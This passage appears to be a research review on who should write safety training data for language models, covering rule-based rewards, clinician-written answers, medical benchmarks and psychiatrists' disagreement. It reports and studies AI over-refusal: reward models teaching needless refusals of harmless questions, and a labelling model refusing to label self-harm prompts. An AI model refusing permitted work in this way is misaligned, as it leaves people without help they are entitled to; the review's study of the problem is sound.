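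The instructions were at fault. The researchers asked for diverse answers to each prompt but did not say how many of the safe prompts should include a refusal marked as bad, and only a third did. Prompts that called for a hard refusal came with a refusal marked as good. Since the two kinds of prompt were equally common, this works out to roughly 2,700 refusals marked as good and 900 marked as bad, which matches the three-to-one imbalance that Mu and colleagues reported.

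The imbalance matters because a reward model learns from pairs. Suppose an annotator collects four replies to a question about stealing a base in baseball, and all of them answer it, some more clearly than others. The reward model learns from these pairs that clear explanations beat muddled ones. None of the pairs shows that "I can't assist with that request" is a bad reply, so the reward model has to extrapolate from other prompts, where that reply usually won. The researchers found that needless refusals scored almost as high as helpful answers. Refusals are also far easier to produce than good explanations, so reinforcement learning soon teaches the model to refuse. Safety data made up only 1% of what the reward model learned from, but that was enough to cause over-refusal.

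To repair the data, the researchers replaced one of the weaker answers to every safe prompt with a refusal from a hand-compiled list of about 50. The model trained on this corrected data, which they used in all their later comparisons, still refused to explain how to steal a base in baseball.

This episode complicates the case for expert writers, because a set of ratings can teach a model the wrong lesson even when every rating is correct. Psychiatrists working under the same instructions could easily have left the same gap, since no one rating a single prompt can see it. To find it, someone has to count the refusals across the whole set.

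Gaps in the instructions also let annotators' own habits into the data. Mu and colleagues say this is why some of their annotators favoured the US suicide hotline. OpenAI's own staff had a similar blind spot. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that they designed most of their safety measures in English and "with a US-centric point of view".

Sometimes it isn't clear what the annotator should be judging. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) gives examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, on which language-model annotators split most evenly between "safe" and "unsafe". Some pair a dangerous question with a harmless answer, so the right label depends on which one the annotator is supposed to assess. In others, the answer looks like a refusal but supplies the information. An instruction that settled such cases would presumably remove some of the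 disagreement, though these results concern agreement between annotators, not the behaviour of a model trained on their labels.

### Rules in place of ratings

Mu and colleagues compared their annotators' data with a method that starts from the same policy and needs far fewer human judgements. They broke the policy into 21 propositions, or true-or-false statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology, states an inability to comply, criticises the user, or contains disallowed content. Rules then rank the combinations for each type of response. A hard refusal that also lectures the user ranks lower, and an answer with disallowed content ranks lowest. For a safe request, the ideal answer complies in full.

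A language model grades each answer by estimating the probability that each proposition is true of it. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions. The largest grader was right 93.6% of the time on average, and 98.3% of the time about whether an answer stated an inability to comply. It did worst, at 82.9%, on whether an answer was complete and accurate, the judgement that depends most on knowing the subject.

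The grader's estimates then adjust the score from an ordinary reward model:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt and $c$ is the answer. The score $R_{\text{rm}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each $\phi_i$ is one of the grader's probabilities, and each $w_i$ is the weight given to that probability. There are only about 20 weights for each type of response.

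To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers of known quality to each prompt. For a prompt that called for a hard refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed ones and an answer containing the forbidden material. The rules give their correct order. For any pair in which answer $a$ should rank above answer $b$, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,a)\big)$$

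which reaches zero once $a$ leads by at least 1. Take some invented numbers. A reward model trained on helpfulness might give bomb-making instructions a score of 2.0 and a refusal 0.5, for a loss of 2.5. If the rules subtract 1.5 from the instructions and add 1.5 to the refusal, the scores become 0.5 and 2.0, and the loss is zero. Fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop.

With this method, any needless refusal the model produces during reinforcement learning loses points, so nobody has to make sure that the training data contains enough bad refusals. The ideal answers among the model's synthetic ones also served as demonstrations, so no person wrote those. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that the company has used such rules since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini.

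### How the trained models compared

The main test measured how large trained models behaved. Researchers on the team graded the answers in random order without knowing which model had produced them. The prompts came from XSTest, a public set of harmless questions that contain alarming words, and from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The graders judged that 283 prompts should get a full answer and 70 a hard refusal.

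| Safety training | Answers with nothing unsafe | Safe prompts not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human ratings and ideal answers | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules and synthetic ideal answers | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 combines the two percentages so that a low value on either drags the total down. For the model trained on human safety data it is

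$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 100.0 \times 84.7}{100.0 + 84.7} = 91.7$$

By this measure, the human safety data left the model worse off than no safety data. But F1 gives the two percentages equal weight, which few developers would do. The human data beat the rules by 2.7 points on safety and trailed them by 12.3 points on needless refusals, so it is the better choice for anyone who thinks a percentage point of unsafe answers is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a point of needless refusals. That weighting seems reasonable for bomb-making and much less so for car theft. Only 70 prompts called for a hard refusal, so the difference between 97.3% and 100% is also just a handful of answers.

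The model trained with rules was less safe than the model trained on human data, and harder prompts made the gap clearer. Mu and colleagues took 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat and scored the answers with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta that was not used in the training. It passed 98.8% of answers from the model trained on human data, 95.2% from the model trained with rules, and 85.7% from the model with no safety training.

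The model trained on human data needlessly refused only 4.5% of the prompts in XSTest, which contains trick questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" (a question about stopping a computer program). XSTest supplied 198 of the safe prompts in the main test. Most of the needless refusals in the main test probably came from the real conversations, which an automatic filter had flagged but the graders judged to deserve an answer. If so, a developer who tests for over-refusal only with trick questions may miss much of it.

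### Demonstrations and reinforcement learning

The most relevant comparison for deciding who should write example answers is in an appendix on medium-sized models. Mu and colleagues scored these models after fine-tuning on the ideal answers, and again after reinforcement learning. Two column headings in the appendix appear to be swapped. As printed, they would make the model trained on human data one of the least safe and the least likely to refuse, which contradicts the rest of the paper. The table below switches them, which doesn't affect F1. The last column gives the share of hard refusals in the ideal style.

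| Training | Nothing unsafe | Safe prompts not refused | F1 | Ideal refusal style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **After fine-tuning only** | | | | |
| Human ideal answers | 90.9% | 88.7% | 89.8 | 53.9% |
| Synthetic ideal answers | 89.7% | 90.0% | 89.9 | 56.2% |
| **After reinforcement learning** | | | | |
| Human answers, human reward model | 99.3% | 75.3% | 85.7 | 93.8% |
| Human answers, human reward model plus rules | 96.2% | 91.7% | 93.9 | 83.5% |
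| Synthetic answers, rules | 94.5% | 93.7% | 94.1 | 76.7% |
| Synthetic answers, no rules | 89.2% | 95.6% | 92.3 | 0.0% |
| No safety answers, rules | 95.8% | 88.8% | 92.2 | 61.7% |

After fine-tuning, it made almost no difference whether the ideal answers came from annotators or from a model. The difference appeared during reinforcement learning, when needless refusals rose from 11.3% to 24.7% with the human reward model and fell from 10.0% to 6.3% with the rules. Adding the rules to the human reward model, while keeping the human demonstrations, lowered needless refusals to 8.3%. The demonstrations were the same with and without the rules, so they can't have been the main cause of the over-refusal. Adding the rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety data also cut needless refusals by about ten percentage points.

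The demonstrations still mattered, because a model trained with the rules but no safety demonstrations needlessly refused 11.2% of safe prompts, nearly twice as many as a model trained with both. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on synthetic demonstrations and then used only the helpfulness reward model. It stayed somewhat safer than one that had never seen the demonstrations (89.2% against 84.9%), but the share of its hard refusals written in the ideal style fell from 56.2% to zero. Reinforcement learning can apparently erase a demonstration's careful wording while leaving some of its effect on safety, so a company that pays experts for their phrasing would also need a reward model that scores that phrasing highly.

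The tie after fine-tuning does not show that writers are interchangeable. Annotators could paste in a model's answer as their ideal one, so the "human" demonstrations probably included a good deal of model text. Nearly half the prompts called for a hard refusal, which is only a sentence or two long and leaves a skilled writer little to improve. The test also used the same propositions as the rules, though on different prompts, which would tend to favour the synthetic answers. It checked for refusals, disallowed content and style, but could have missed a wrong dose in an otherwise compliant answer.

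The human data was clearly better in one respect, the style of refusals. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on it used the ideal style in 93.8% of hard refusals, against 76.7% for the model trained on synthetic answers with rules. The annotators had practised for months and evidently knew what a good refusal looked like. The amount of data also mattered. When the researchers cut the human safety data to 518 answers, the number they had labelled for the grader, F1 after reinforcement learning fell to 81.5. The comparison with the rules is rough, because annotators labelled these answers and the researchers labelled the grader's.

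### Judges that recognise refusals better than answers

Over-refusal can come from the grader as well as from the instructions. When Mu and colleagues used smaller models as graders, the models trained on their scores refused more, possibly because a short apology is easier to recognise than a good answer. With the smallest grader, the combined reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one in 5% of comparisons on prompts that called for a hard refusal, but in 33% on safe prompts. With the largest grader, those figures were 0.3% and 1.5%. Human annotators who don't know a subject may have the same difficulty. They can tell that a refusal follows the rules, but not whether an explanation of drug interactions is correct. The study didn't test this, but it is a better argument for using subject experts than anything in the comparison of demonstrations.

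Models that label data can also refuse to do the labelling. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) had a language model assign attributes to 200 prompts, and it returned usable labels for 192. For the other eight, it wrote a refusal or urged the reader to seek help. All eight were among the 22 prompts that carried labels for both harm and self-harm. The model labelled all 19 self-harm prompts that were merely likely to attract needless refusals. Its overall success rate was 96%, but it failed on more than a third of the prompts in the most serious group. Anyone who dropped the failed items would have unintentionally changed the balance of the data. Mu and colleagues used a grader trained only to be helpful, because it was more precise at labelling disallowed content.

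The mix of prompts used in reinforcement learning also affects how a model refuses. Mu and colleagues found that raising the ratio of hard-refusal prompts to safe ones made models safer but also more prone to over-refusal. Soft refusals were poor at first, when the model saw only about a quarter as many soft-refusal prompts as safe ones. Making the numbers roughly equal improved the style of soft refusals without harming the other results. A developer whose model handles distressed users clumsily might therefore check how many prompts from such users it trained on before replacing the writers.

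Rules also have gaps, because they enforce only what their writers thought of. This study used a simplified policy covering four subject areas. A real policy would need many more propositions, some of them hard to phrase as yes-or-no questions. For soft refusals, the rules favour answers that provide no resources such as links or phone numbers. This avoids giving an American hotline to people in other countries, but it also withholds the number from Americans. The researchers' example of an ideal reply to "How can I kill myself?" expresses sorrow, says that people care and suggests talking to a mental health professional, but it ends with "Unfortunately, I cannot help with that request." A suicidal reader might well take that sentence as a rejection. No clinicians or other subject experts took part in the study.

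## What clinicians add when they write or judge the answers

OpenAI brought in clinicians the following year, and in large numbers. In October 2025 the company updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped. They belonged to a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries, and each did one or more of four jobs:

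- writing ideal responses to prompts about mental health
- analysing the model's responses from a clinical point of view
- rating the safety of responses from different models
- advising OpenAI on its general approach

Of the clinicians' tasks, only writing ideal responses could produce demonstrations. OpenAI doesn't say how many clinicians did this, how many responses they wrote, or whether it trained the model on them or only used them as a standard for judging. Outside experts also reviewed OpenAI's definitions and policies, which it keeps in detailed guides called taxonomies. These guides describe sensitive conversations and good and bad ways to respond, and OpenAI uses them both to teach the model and to score it.

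### How much the model improved

Psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations from the new model and earlier ones. In conversations about psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms (677 responses), they found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. It gave 52% fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm (630 responses) and 42% fewer in those involving emotional reliance (507 responses), where a user's attachment to the chatbot crowds out other people or obligations.

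OpenAI also ran automated tests on more than 1,000 hard conversations for each subject, with a language model as the grader. These tests compared the new version with the GPT-5 of August 2025, not with GPT-4o. The share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92% on psychosis and mania, from 77% to 91% on suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance. The company also estimated the change in real conversations. The table shows all three measures as the fall in undesired responses.

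| Subject | Clinicians' ratings (against GPT-4o) | Automated tests (against August's GPT-5) | Real conversations (against August's GPT-5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 39% | about 90% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | about 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | about 95% | about 80% |

The clinicians' figure is the lowest in every row, even though GPT-4o should have been easy to beat. In *DelusionEval* (2026), an outside test of how chatbots behave with delusional users, GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 Turbo, the model it replaced. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of patient records, cites simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations. Noise may explain part of the clinicians' result, since they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, and even a perfect model would have received some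 bad marks. The automated grader also checks for the behaviour that OpenAI's guides describe and that the company had trained the model to show, whereas a psychiatrist may object to something the guides never mention.

OpenAI published the clinicians' results only as relative falls, so a 39% fall could mean that bad responses dropped from 50 in every hundred to about 30, or from 10 to about 6.

The choice of test cases also inflates the automated gains. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built these tests around cases its existing models were getting wrong. A new model that is no better overall will usually score higher on them, because it won't make all the same mistakes. The system card for a later model, GPT-5.1, describes such tests as close to a "worst case", typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models. The August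 model's 27% is therefore weak evidence of how it treated most people.

### What else could explain the gains

OpenAI has published no comparison that isolates the effect of the clinicians' answers. It would have to train the same model with and without them, or replace them with answers that contractors wrote to the same prompts from the same guides. GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ in far more than their mental health training, and the clinicians' ratings or policy advice may have had more effect than any answers they wrote. OpenAI had also begun to route some sensitive conversations to safer models.

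The addendum reports automated scores for 13 subjects, and the October model beat the August one on 12 of them, including several where a psychiatrist would have had little to contribute. On advice about non-violent crime, the share of responses with nothing disallowed rose from 72.0% to 80.0%. On instructions for self-harm it rose by a similar amount, from 80.5% to 89.0%. The gains on psychosis and emotional reliance were much larger, so the work on those subjects probably had an effect of its own. But that work included new guides and tests as well as whatever the clinicians wrote.

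A newer model can also be better than an older one in one clinical respect and worse in another. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-5, in mental health scenarios. On a ten-point scale, the score for detecting a crisis rose from 8.03 to 8.95, while advice safety fell from 9.79 to 9.28. In a scenario about panic attacks, advice safety fell from 9.68 to 7.64. A company that asked its clinicians to judge only crisis detection would have missed the decline in advice safety.

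Neither of OpenAI's October documents reports over-refusal. The addendum's main measure is whether a response contains anything the policy disallows, and a model that answered every sad message with a hotline number might score very well. This omission matters because real emergencies are rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a model wrongly treated 1% of ordinary messages as emergencies, its false alarms would outnumber the real cases by about a hundred to one.

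OpenAI came a little closer to checking this in 2026. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* describes short, model-written notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. Forensic psychologists and suicide prevention specialists advised on when to create a note, how much of the past to include, and how long to keep using it. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% on suicide and self-harm and by 16% on harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, they improved by 39% on suicide and self-harm and by 52% on harm to others. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes. That is reassuring, but it doesn't measure needless refusals, and the clinicians' role in this project was to advise on rules.

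### Sixty-five example answers from clinicians

Two years before OpenAI's update, Google had come closer to directly testing clinicians' demonstrations. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) started with Flan-PaLM, a general model that already followed instructions, and adapted it to medicine with 65 example answers from clinicians. They trained only a short string of numbers that goes in front of every prompt, a method called prompt tuning, which takes less compute than retraining the whole model. They named the result Med-PaLM.

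A panel of clinicians then answered 140 other health questions, most of them common web searches. Nine clinicians on a separate panel judged these answers and the two models' answers without knowing the source. Each answer was judged by one clinician.

| Share of answers that | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree with the scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
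| omit important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| contain wrong or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |

These results come from a trained model, so they are more relevant than most of the evidence about clinicians. Like Solaiman and Dennison's 80 answers, the 65 examples had a large effect for such a small number. But the share of answers with wrong or inappropriate content didn't fall, and in fact rose slightly, by about four answers in 140. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to write longer answers, which leave out less but have more room for mistakes. If so, the examples taught it what a thorough medical answer looks like but not much medicine.

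It's unclear whether the examples had to come from clinicians, because Singhal and colleagues didn't train a version on answers by anyone else. A good medical journalist might have produced much of the same improvement. The researchers also didn't count refusals.

### Specialists who score below the model

In 2023, clinicians still wrote clearly better answers than Med-PaLM. Laypeople found 91.1% of the clinicians' answers helpful, compared with 80.3% of the model's. By 2026, models were writing better answers than clinicians, at least on OpenAI's tests.

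In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations in which a clinician asks a model for help. For comparison, it had physicians write their own responses to tasks in their specialty, with unlimited time and web access (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*). The physicians scored 43.7 out of 100, the ordinary GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and GPT-5.4 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of ChatGPT with medical search and other tools, scored 59.0 (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*).

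The meaning of these numbers depends on the scoring. *InclusionMed* (2026), a later benchmark that includes the test, explains that physicians wrote a separate marking scheme, or rubric, for each case. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes for the original HealthBench, each item in a rubric has a number of points, which can be negative, and a grader marks it as met or not met. The basic score for an answer is

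$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{sum of points for all items met}}{\text{sum of all positive points}}$$

A hypothetical rubric for the paracetamol question gives 5 points for the dose limits, 3 for a warning about other remedies that contain the drug, and 2 for advice to get help after an overdose, and deducts 6 for stating the toxic threshold. A doctor who correctly gives only the limits scores 50%. The full safe completion scores 100%. A toxicologist who covers everything and adds the threshold scores 40%.

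A brief answer can therefore be entirely correct and still score badly, and busy doctors tend to be brief. HealthBench Professional adjusts for length, which should reduce this effect but may not remove it. The absolute scores also make the answers look worse than they are, since a score of 59 doesn't mean that four answers in ten are wrong. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations from their daily work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate.

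OpenAI also made the test hard on purpose. In about a third of the examples, doctors were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. This probably put the models at a disadvantage, since nobody chose cases to expose the physicians' weaknesses. On the other hand, OpenAI wrote the test and built the winning model, and the grader may give higher scores to answers written in the models' style. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, the original HealthBench relied on a single automated grader, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI checked against physicians' judgements.

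The same model scored 10.9 points higher with the clinicians' workspace, a gain more than twice as large as its lead over the physicians without the workspace. The Decoder notes that it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the workspace and how much from the way OpenAI built the test. If search and other tools account for most of the gain, they may be a better investment than more example answers.

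OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a second comparison, this time with human judges. Physicians responded to representative health conversations with unlimited time and the internet, but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's above the physicians' on every criterion, including accuracy and completeness. The model's responses also had fewer missed warning signs and fewer failures to ask for needed information. This counts against the idea that a model trained on a pharmacist's answers would learn the habit of asking for missing details. Professionals may well ask in person, where the patient can reply at once, but forget to when they write a single response.

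If a model's own answers are better than the specialist's, supervised fine-tuning on the specialist's answers could make the model worse. But a psychiatrist whose answers are usually worse than the model's may still write better ones in the few cases where the model is dangerously wrong, and those are the answers worth paying for. OpenAI's headline scores are averages, so they don't show how often this happens.

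None of this shows who should write refusals. HealthBench Professional covers consultations about patients, documentation and medical research, all legitimate requests from professionals. The physicians taking part never had to refuse a dangerous request or judge whether a stranger was suicidal.

### Knowing what is right and writing it well

Studies of emotional support come closer to the sensitive requests that a chatbot gets from the public. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) used 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public message board where licensed therapists answer mental health questions. The researchers paired one therapist's answer to each question with an answer from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama, which they had given no special instructions. Then 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists each rated the answers to three questions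 on five-point scales for qualities such as clarity, support and respect. The researchers didn't mention AI until the ratings were complete.

The public rated the models' answers higher on all five scales, and the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (every p-value was below $10^{-7}$). The therapists also tended to rate the models' answers higher on those scales and on a sixth, which measured whether an answer was professionally acceptable. Their evidence is weaker because there were only 23 of them, and only three of their 18 comparisons met the strictest statistical threshold the researchers applied.

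Some of the therapists may have written their answers quickly, since they were posting on a message board and not writing examples for a company. The researchers also checked every answer to make sure it contained nothing harmful, so the study can't show how often a model writes something dangerous. That risk is the main reason to want a clinician involved. The ratings cover only how the answers came across, and nobody measured whether the answers helped anyone or trained a model on them.

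The therapists' answers were shorter and scored better on a standard readability formula, but raters found the models' answers clearer. The therapists also wrote "I" more often and hedged less. A personal voice may be a virtue in a therapist, but it's awkward in an example answer, because a model that learns to imitate "I often see this with my clients" will claim experience it doesn't have.

People's trust did not match their ratings. About three-quarters of the public said they would rather take such a question to a human therapist than to a chatbot. Only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend a chatbot even for general information. Wang and colleagues quote a therapist who worried that chatbots "can miss crucial information", including signs that someone is in danger.

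Training in emotional support doesn't guarantee better writing either. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared replies to ten short accounts of good and bad experiences. The replies came from GPT-4, five trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line, and five crowdworkers whom research staff had picked from a group of ten for the compassion in their replies. In one experiment, readers rated GPT-4's replies 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the volunteers' 3.47. In another, GPT-4's replies scored 4.06 and the crowdworkers' 3.60.

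In a further comparison, readers found the crowdworkers' replies no less compassionate than the volunteers' and preferred neither. The researchers had therefore matched a trained group simply by having ten people write and keeping the best half, but with five writers on each side, this is suggestive at best. The volunteers normally talk to callers on the phone, where tone of voice and timing matter more than phrasing. The task also required replies to be kind but not to be safe, and a kind reply to a suicidal message can still fail to ask whether the person has a means of suicide within reach.

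GPT-4's advantage in warmth appears across medicine. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a review that pooled nine studies of GPT-4, found that raters judged its answers more empathic than clinicians' by about one standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a typical GPT-4 answer would be rated more empathic than about 85% of the clinicians' answers. The gap varied widely between studies.

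Models of that period were less impressive as judges. In a 2025 study summarised in *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, McBain and colleagues had three of them rate how appropriate various replies would be in 24 scenarios, using a questionnaire for people who counsel suicidal clients. All three models rated the replies more appropriate than expert suicidologists did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closer to the experts than trained mental health professionals usually do, GPT-4o was about level with counsellors who hold a master's degree, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was about level with untrained school staff.

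A model can therefore write a warm, fluent reply and still fail to identify what is wrong with someone else's. Clinicians often seem to have the opposite difficulty. They recognize dangerous replies, but the replies they write are short and plain, and readers like them less. OpenAI's use of its physicians fits this pattern. By June 2026 they had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and the company was turning their comments into rubrics. Current models are better judges than those of 2024, so the clinicians' advantage in judging may not last.

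### Biologists, chemists and lawyers

Outside medicine, published refusals or safe completions written by subject experts are hard to find in biology, chemistry and law, and it is unclear whether any exist in computer security. Companies may have commissioned some and kept them private, since a good safe completion about a pathogen shows where the developer draws the line. Biologists have published test prompts instead. For *BioTIER* (2026), 15 experts with doctorates wrote 542 prompts, 398 that a model should refuse for general users and 144 that it should answer. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed unanimous or near-unanimous support to stay in.

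*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) works in a similar way. Fourteen experts wrote 107 laboratory tasks, 61 routine and 46 imitating misuse. The models that refused more of the dangerous tasks also refused more of the routine ones, so they seem to differ more in general caution than in their ability to tell the two apart. Pairs like these need a biologist, because an outsider can't easily tell which of two requests to purify a protein is worrying.

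In law, experts have mostly judged answers rather than written them. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), seven legal experts from a Japanese university graded models' essays, each in one subject. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025) compared professional lawyers' scores with a language model's on answers to 50 legal questions. The lawyers ranked GPT-4.1 mini first and Gemini 2.0 Flash second, while the model grader ranked Gemini first. Both ranked Llama 3 last. A model may be good enough to weed out the worst answers, and lawyers may be more useful for choosing among the good ones, though 50 questions is a small sample.

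## When experts disagree, and how panels settle on an answer

Experts hired to write example answers will disagree about what to write, and supervised fine-tuning copies their disagreement into the model. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate model answers about mental health, and the three agreed poorly on every quality they rated. The psychiatrists did not write any answers themselves, and the researchers did not train a model on the ratings.

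### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 answers to invented messages about conditions ranging from ADHD to psychosis. The psychiatrists rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, two about harm and six about quality. They used a shared rubric that described each score in words, and practised with it together for 90 minutes before they started. They did not know which model had written each answer.

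Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from differences between the answers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}$ is the variance between answers, and $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ is the variance from some raters being stricter than others on all answers. The residual is the remaining variance, including differences of opinion about particular answers and each rater's own inconsistency. A value of 1 would mean that the raters agreed on the score for every answer. Researchers conventionally call values below 0.40 poor.

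The table gives each factor's correlation and each psychiatrist's average score. It labels each psychiatrist by the outlook they described in an interview afterwards.

| Factor | ICC | Safety-first | Engagement | Cultural context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
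| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The average of several ratings is steadier than a single rating. With three raters, the correlation rises to between 0.22 and 0.56. The standard formula for such averages implies that reaching 0.75 would take eight psychiatrists for active listening and 32 for boundaries. Few companies will pay 32 psychiatrists to rate each answer, and an average rating of disclaimers wouldn't tell a writer whether to include one.

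The psychiatrists also disagreed more about some subjects than others. For each answer, Jafari and colleagues calculated the average distance of the three ratings from their mean, which is 0.44 for ratings of 4, 4 and 5, and 0.67 for ratings of 3, 4 and 5. Answers about ADHD averaged 0.46, those about self-harm 0.57 and those about suicidal thoughts 0.60. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.022), but it is only about a seventh of a point. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed subjects, though hallucinations scored slightly higher than suicide in their table.

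### How three outlooks would change one answer

In the interviews, the safety-first psychiatrist said they asked of every response, "could this hurt someone?" They generally passed answers that avoided harm, even if those answers offered little else. The second psychiatrist worried about replies so cold or generic that the person closes the chat and never tries again. The third stressed that a reply may suit one cultural community and be wrong for another. This psychiatrist gave high marks for boundaries only when the model explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional.

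One of the study's messages comes from someone who has been drinking more often, with longer hangovers and trouble at work, and whose wife wants them to cut back. None of the psychiatrists wrote a reply, but the interviews suggest how each might edit one. A safety-first editor would probably warn near the top that people who drink heavily every day shouldn't stop suddenly, because withdrawal can be dangerous. An editor concerned with engagement would open by acknowledging how hard this is to admit, suggest one manageable step for the week, and move the warning down so that it doesn't frighten the person away. The third would state plainly that the assistant is an AI, and would avoid assuming that the person can see a doctor or that their family would accept a support group.

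A single reply could include much of this. The edits conflict mainly over which one goes in the opening sentence and how much fits. Three people can score a mediocre answer differently and still all approve of the same corrected version, which is what matters for demonstrations. We can't tell from the study whether such a version exists.

The dispute over boundaries seems to owe less to clinical philosophy than to how each psychiatrist read the rubric. The third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a score of 2. The rubric's description of a 2 begins "No disclaimer", and a 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role, so this was close to a literal reading. The safety-first psychiatrist was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A developer can settle this conflict, which Jafari and colleagues call irreducible, with one sentence in the behaviour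 policy. OpenAI did so when it ruled against opening a reply to a suicidal user with a statement that the assistant isn't a therapist. A psychiatrist who dislikes such a rule may still be able to apply it.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* separates three causes of disagreement that need different remedies: annotators misunderstand the task, the policy is unclear, or people's values differ. The argument about disclaimers seems to be a difference in values that affected the scores because the rule was unclear.

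In the rubric, a harm score of 5 means no foreseeable harm, but Jafari and colleagues write that higher scores meant more harm. They conclude that the third psychiatrist saw the answers as both more dangerous and less helpful than the others did. The psychiatrists had the rubric on screen as they worked, so the third probably considered the answers safer than the others did and objected instead to their tone and missing disclaimers.

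### What the low correlations leave open

A study of three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, can show that experts sometimes disagree this much, but not how often. Jafari and colleagues accept this and call their result an existence proof. One psychiatrist's strictness accounts for much of the gap on boundaries and empathy, so the results might have been different with another psychiatrist in that person's place. Each psychiatrist also rated each answer only once, so some of the disagreement may come from ratings that the same psychiatrist would have changed a week later.

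The correlation also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. Suppose differences between raters contribute a variance of 0.5. If the answers range from dreadful to excellent, with a variance of 1.5, the correlation is 0.75. If the same raters score answers that are all fairly good, with a variance of 0.1, it drops to 0.17, even though they disagree no more than before. Something like this probably happened in the study, because all four models were capable and most of the average scores are high. The narrow range of quality can't explain a gap of 1.69 points on boundaries, but it could explain much of why the figures for correctness and harm are low.

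Not all of the disagreement would damage a reward model. A reward model can learn from one person's preference between two answers, and a psychiatrist who marks everything a point lower still has the same preferences. But a psychiatrist who gives 92% of answers the same score expresses no preference between most pairs, so the model learns about boundaries from the other two.

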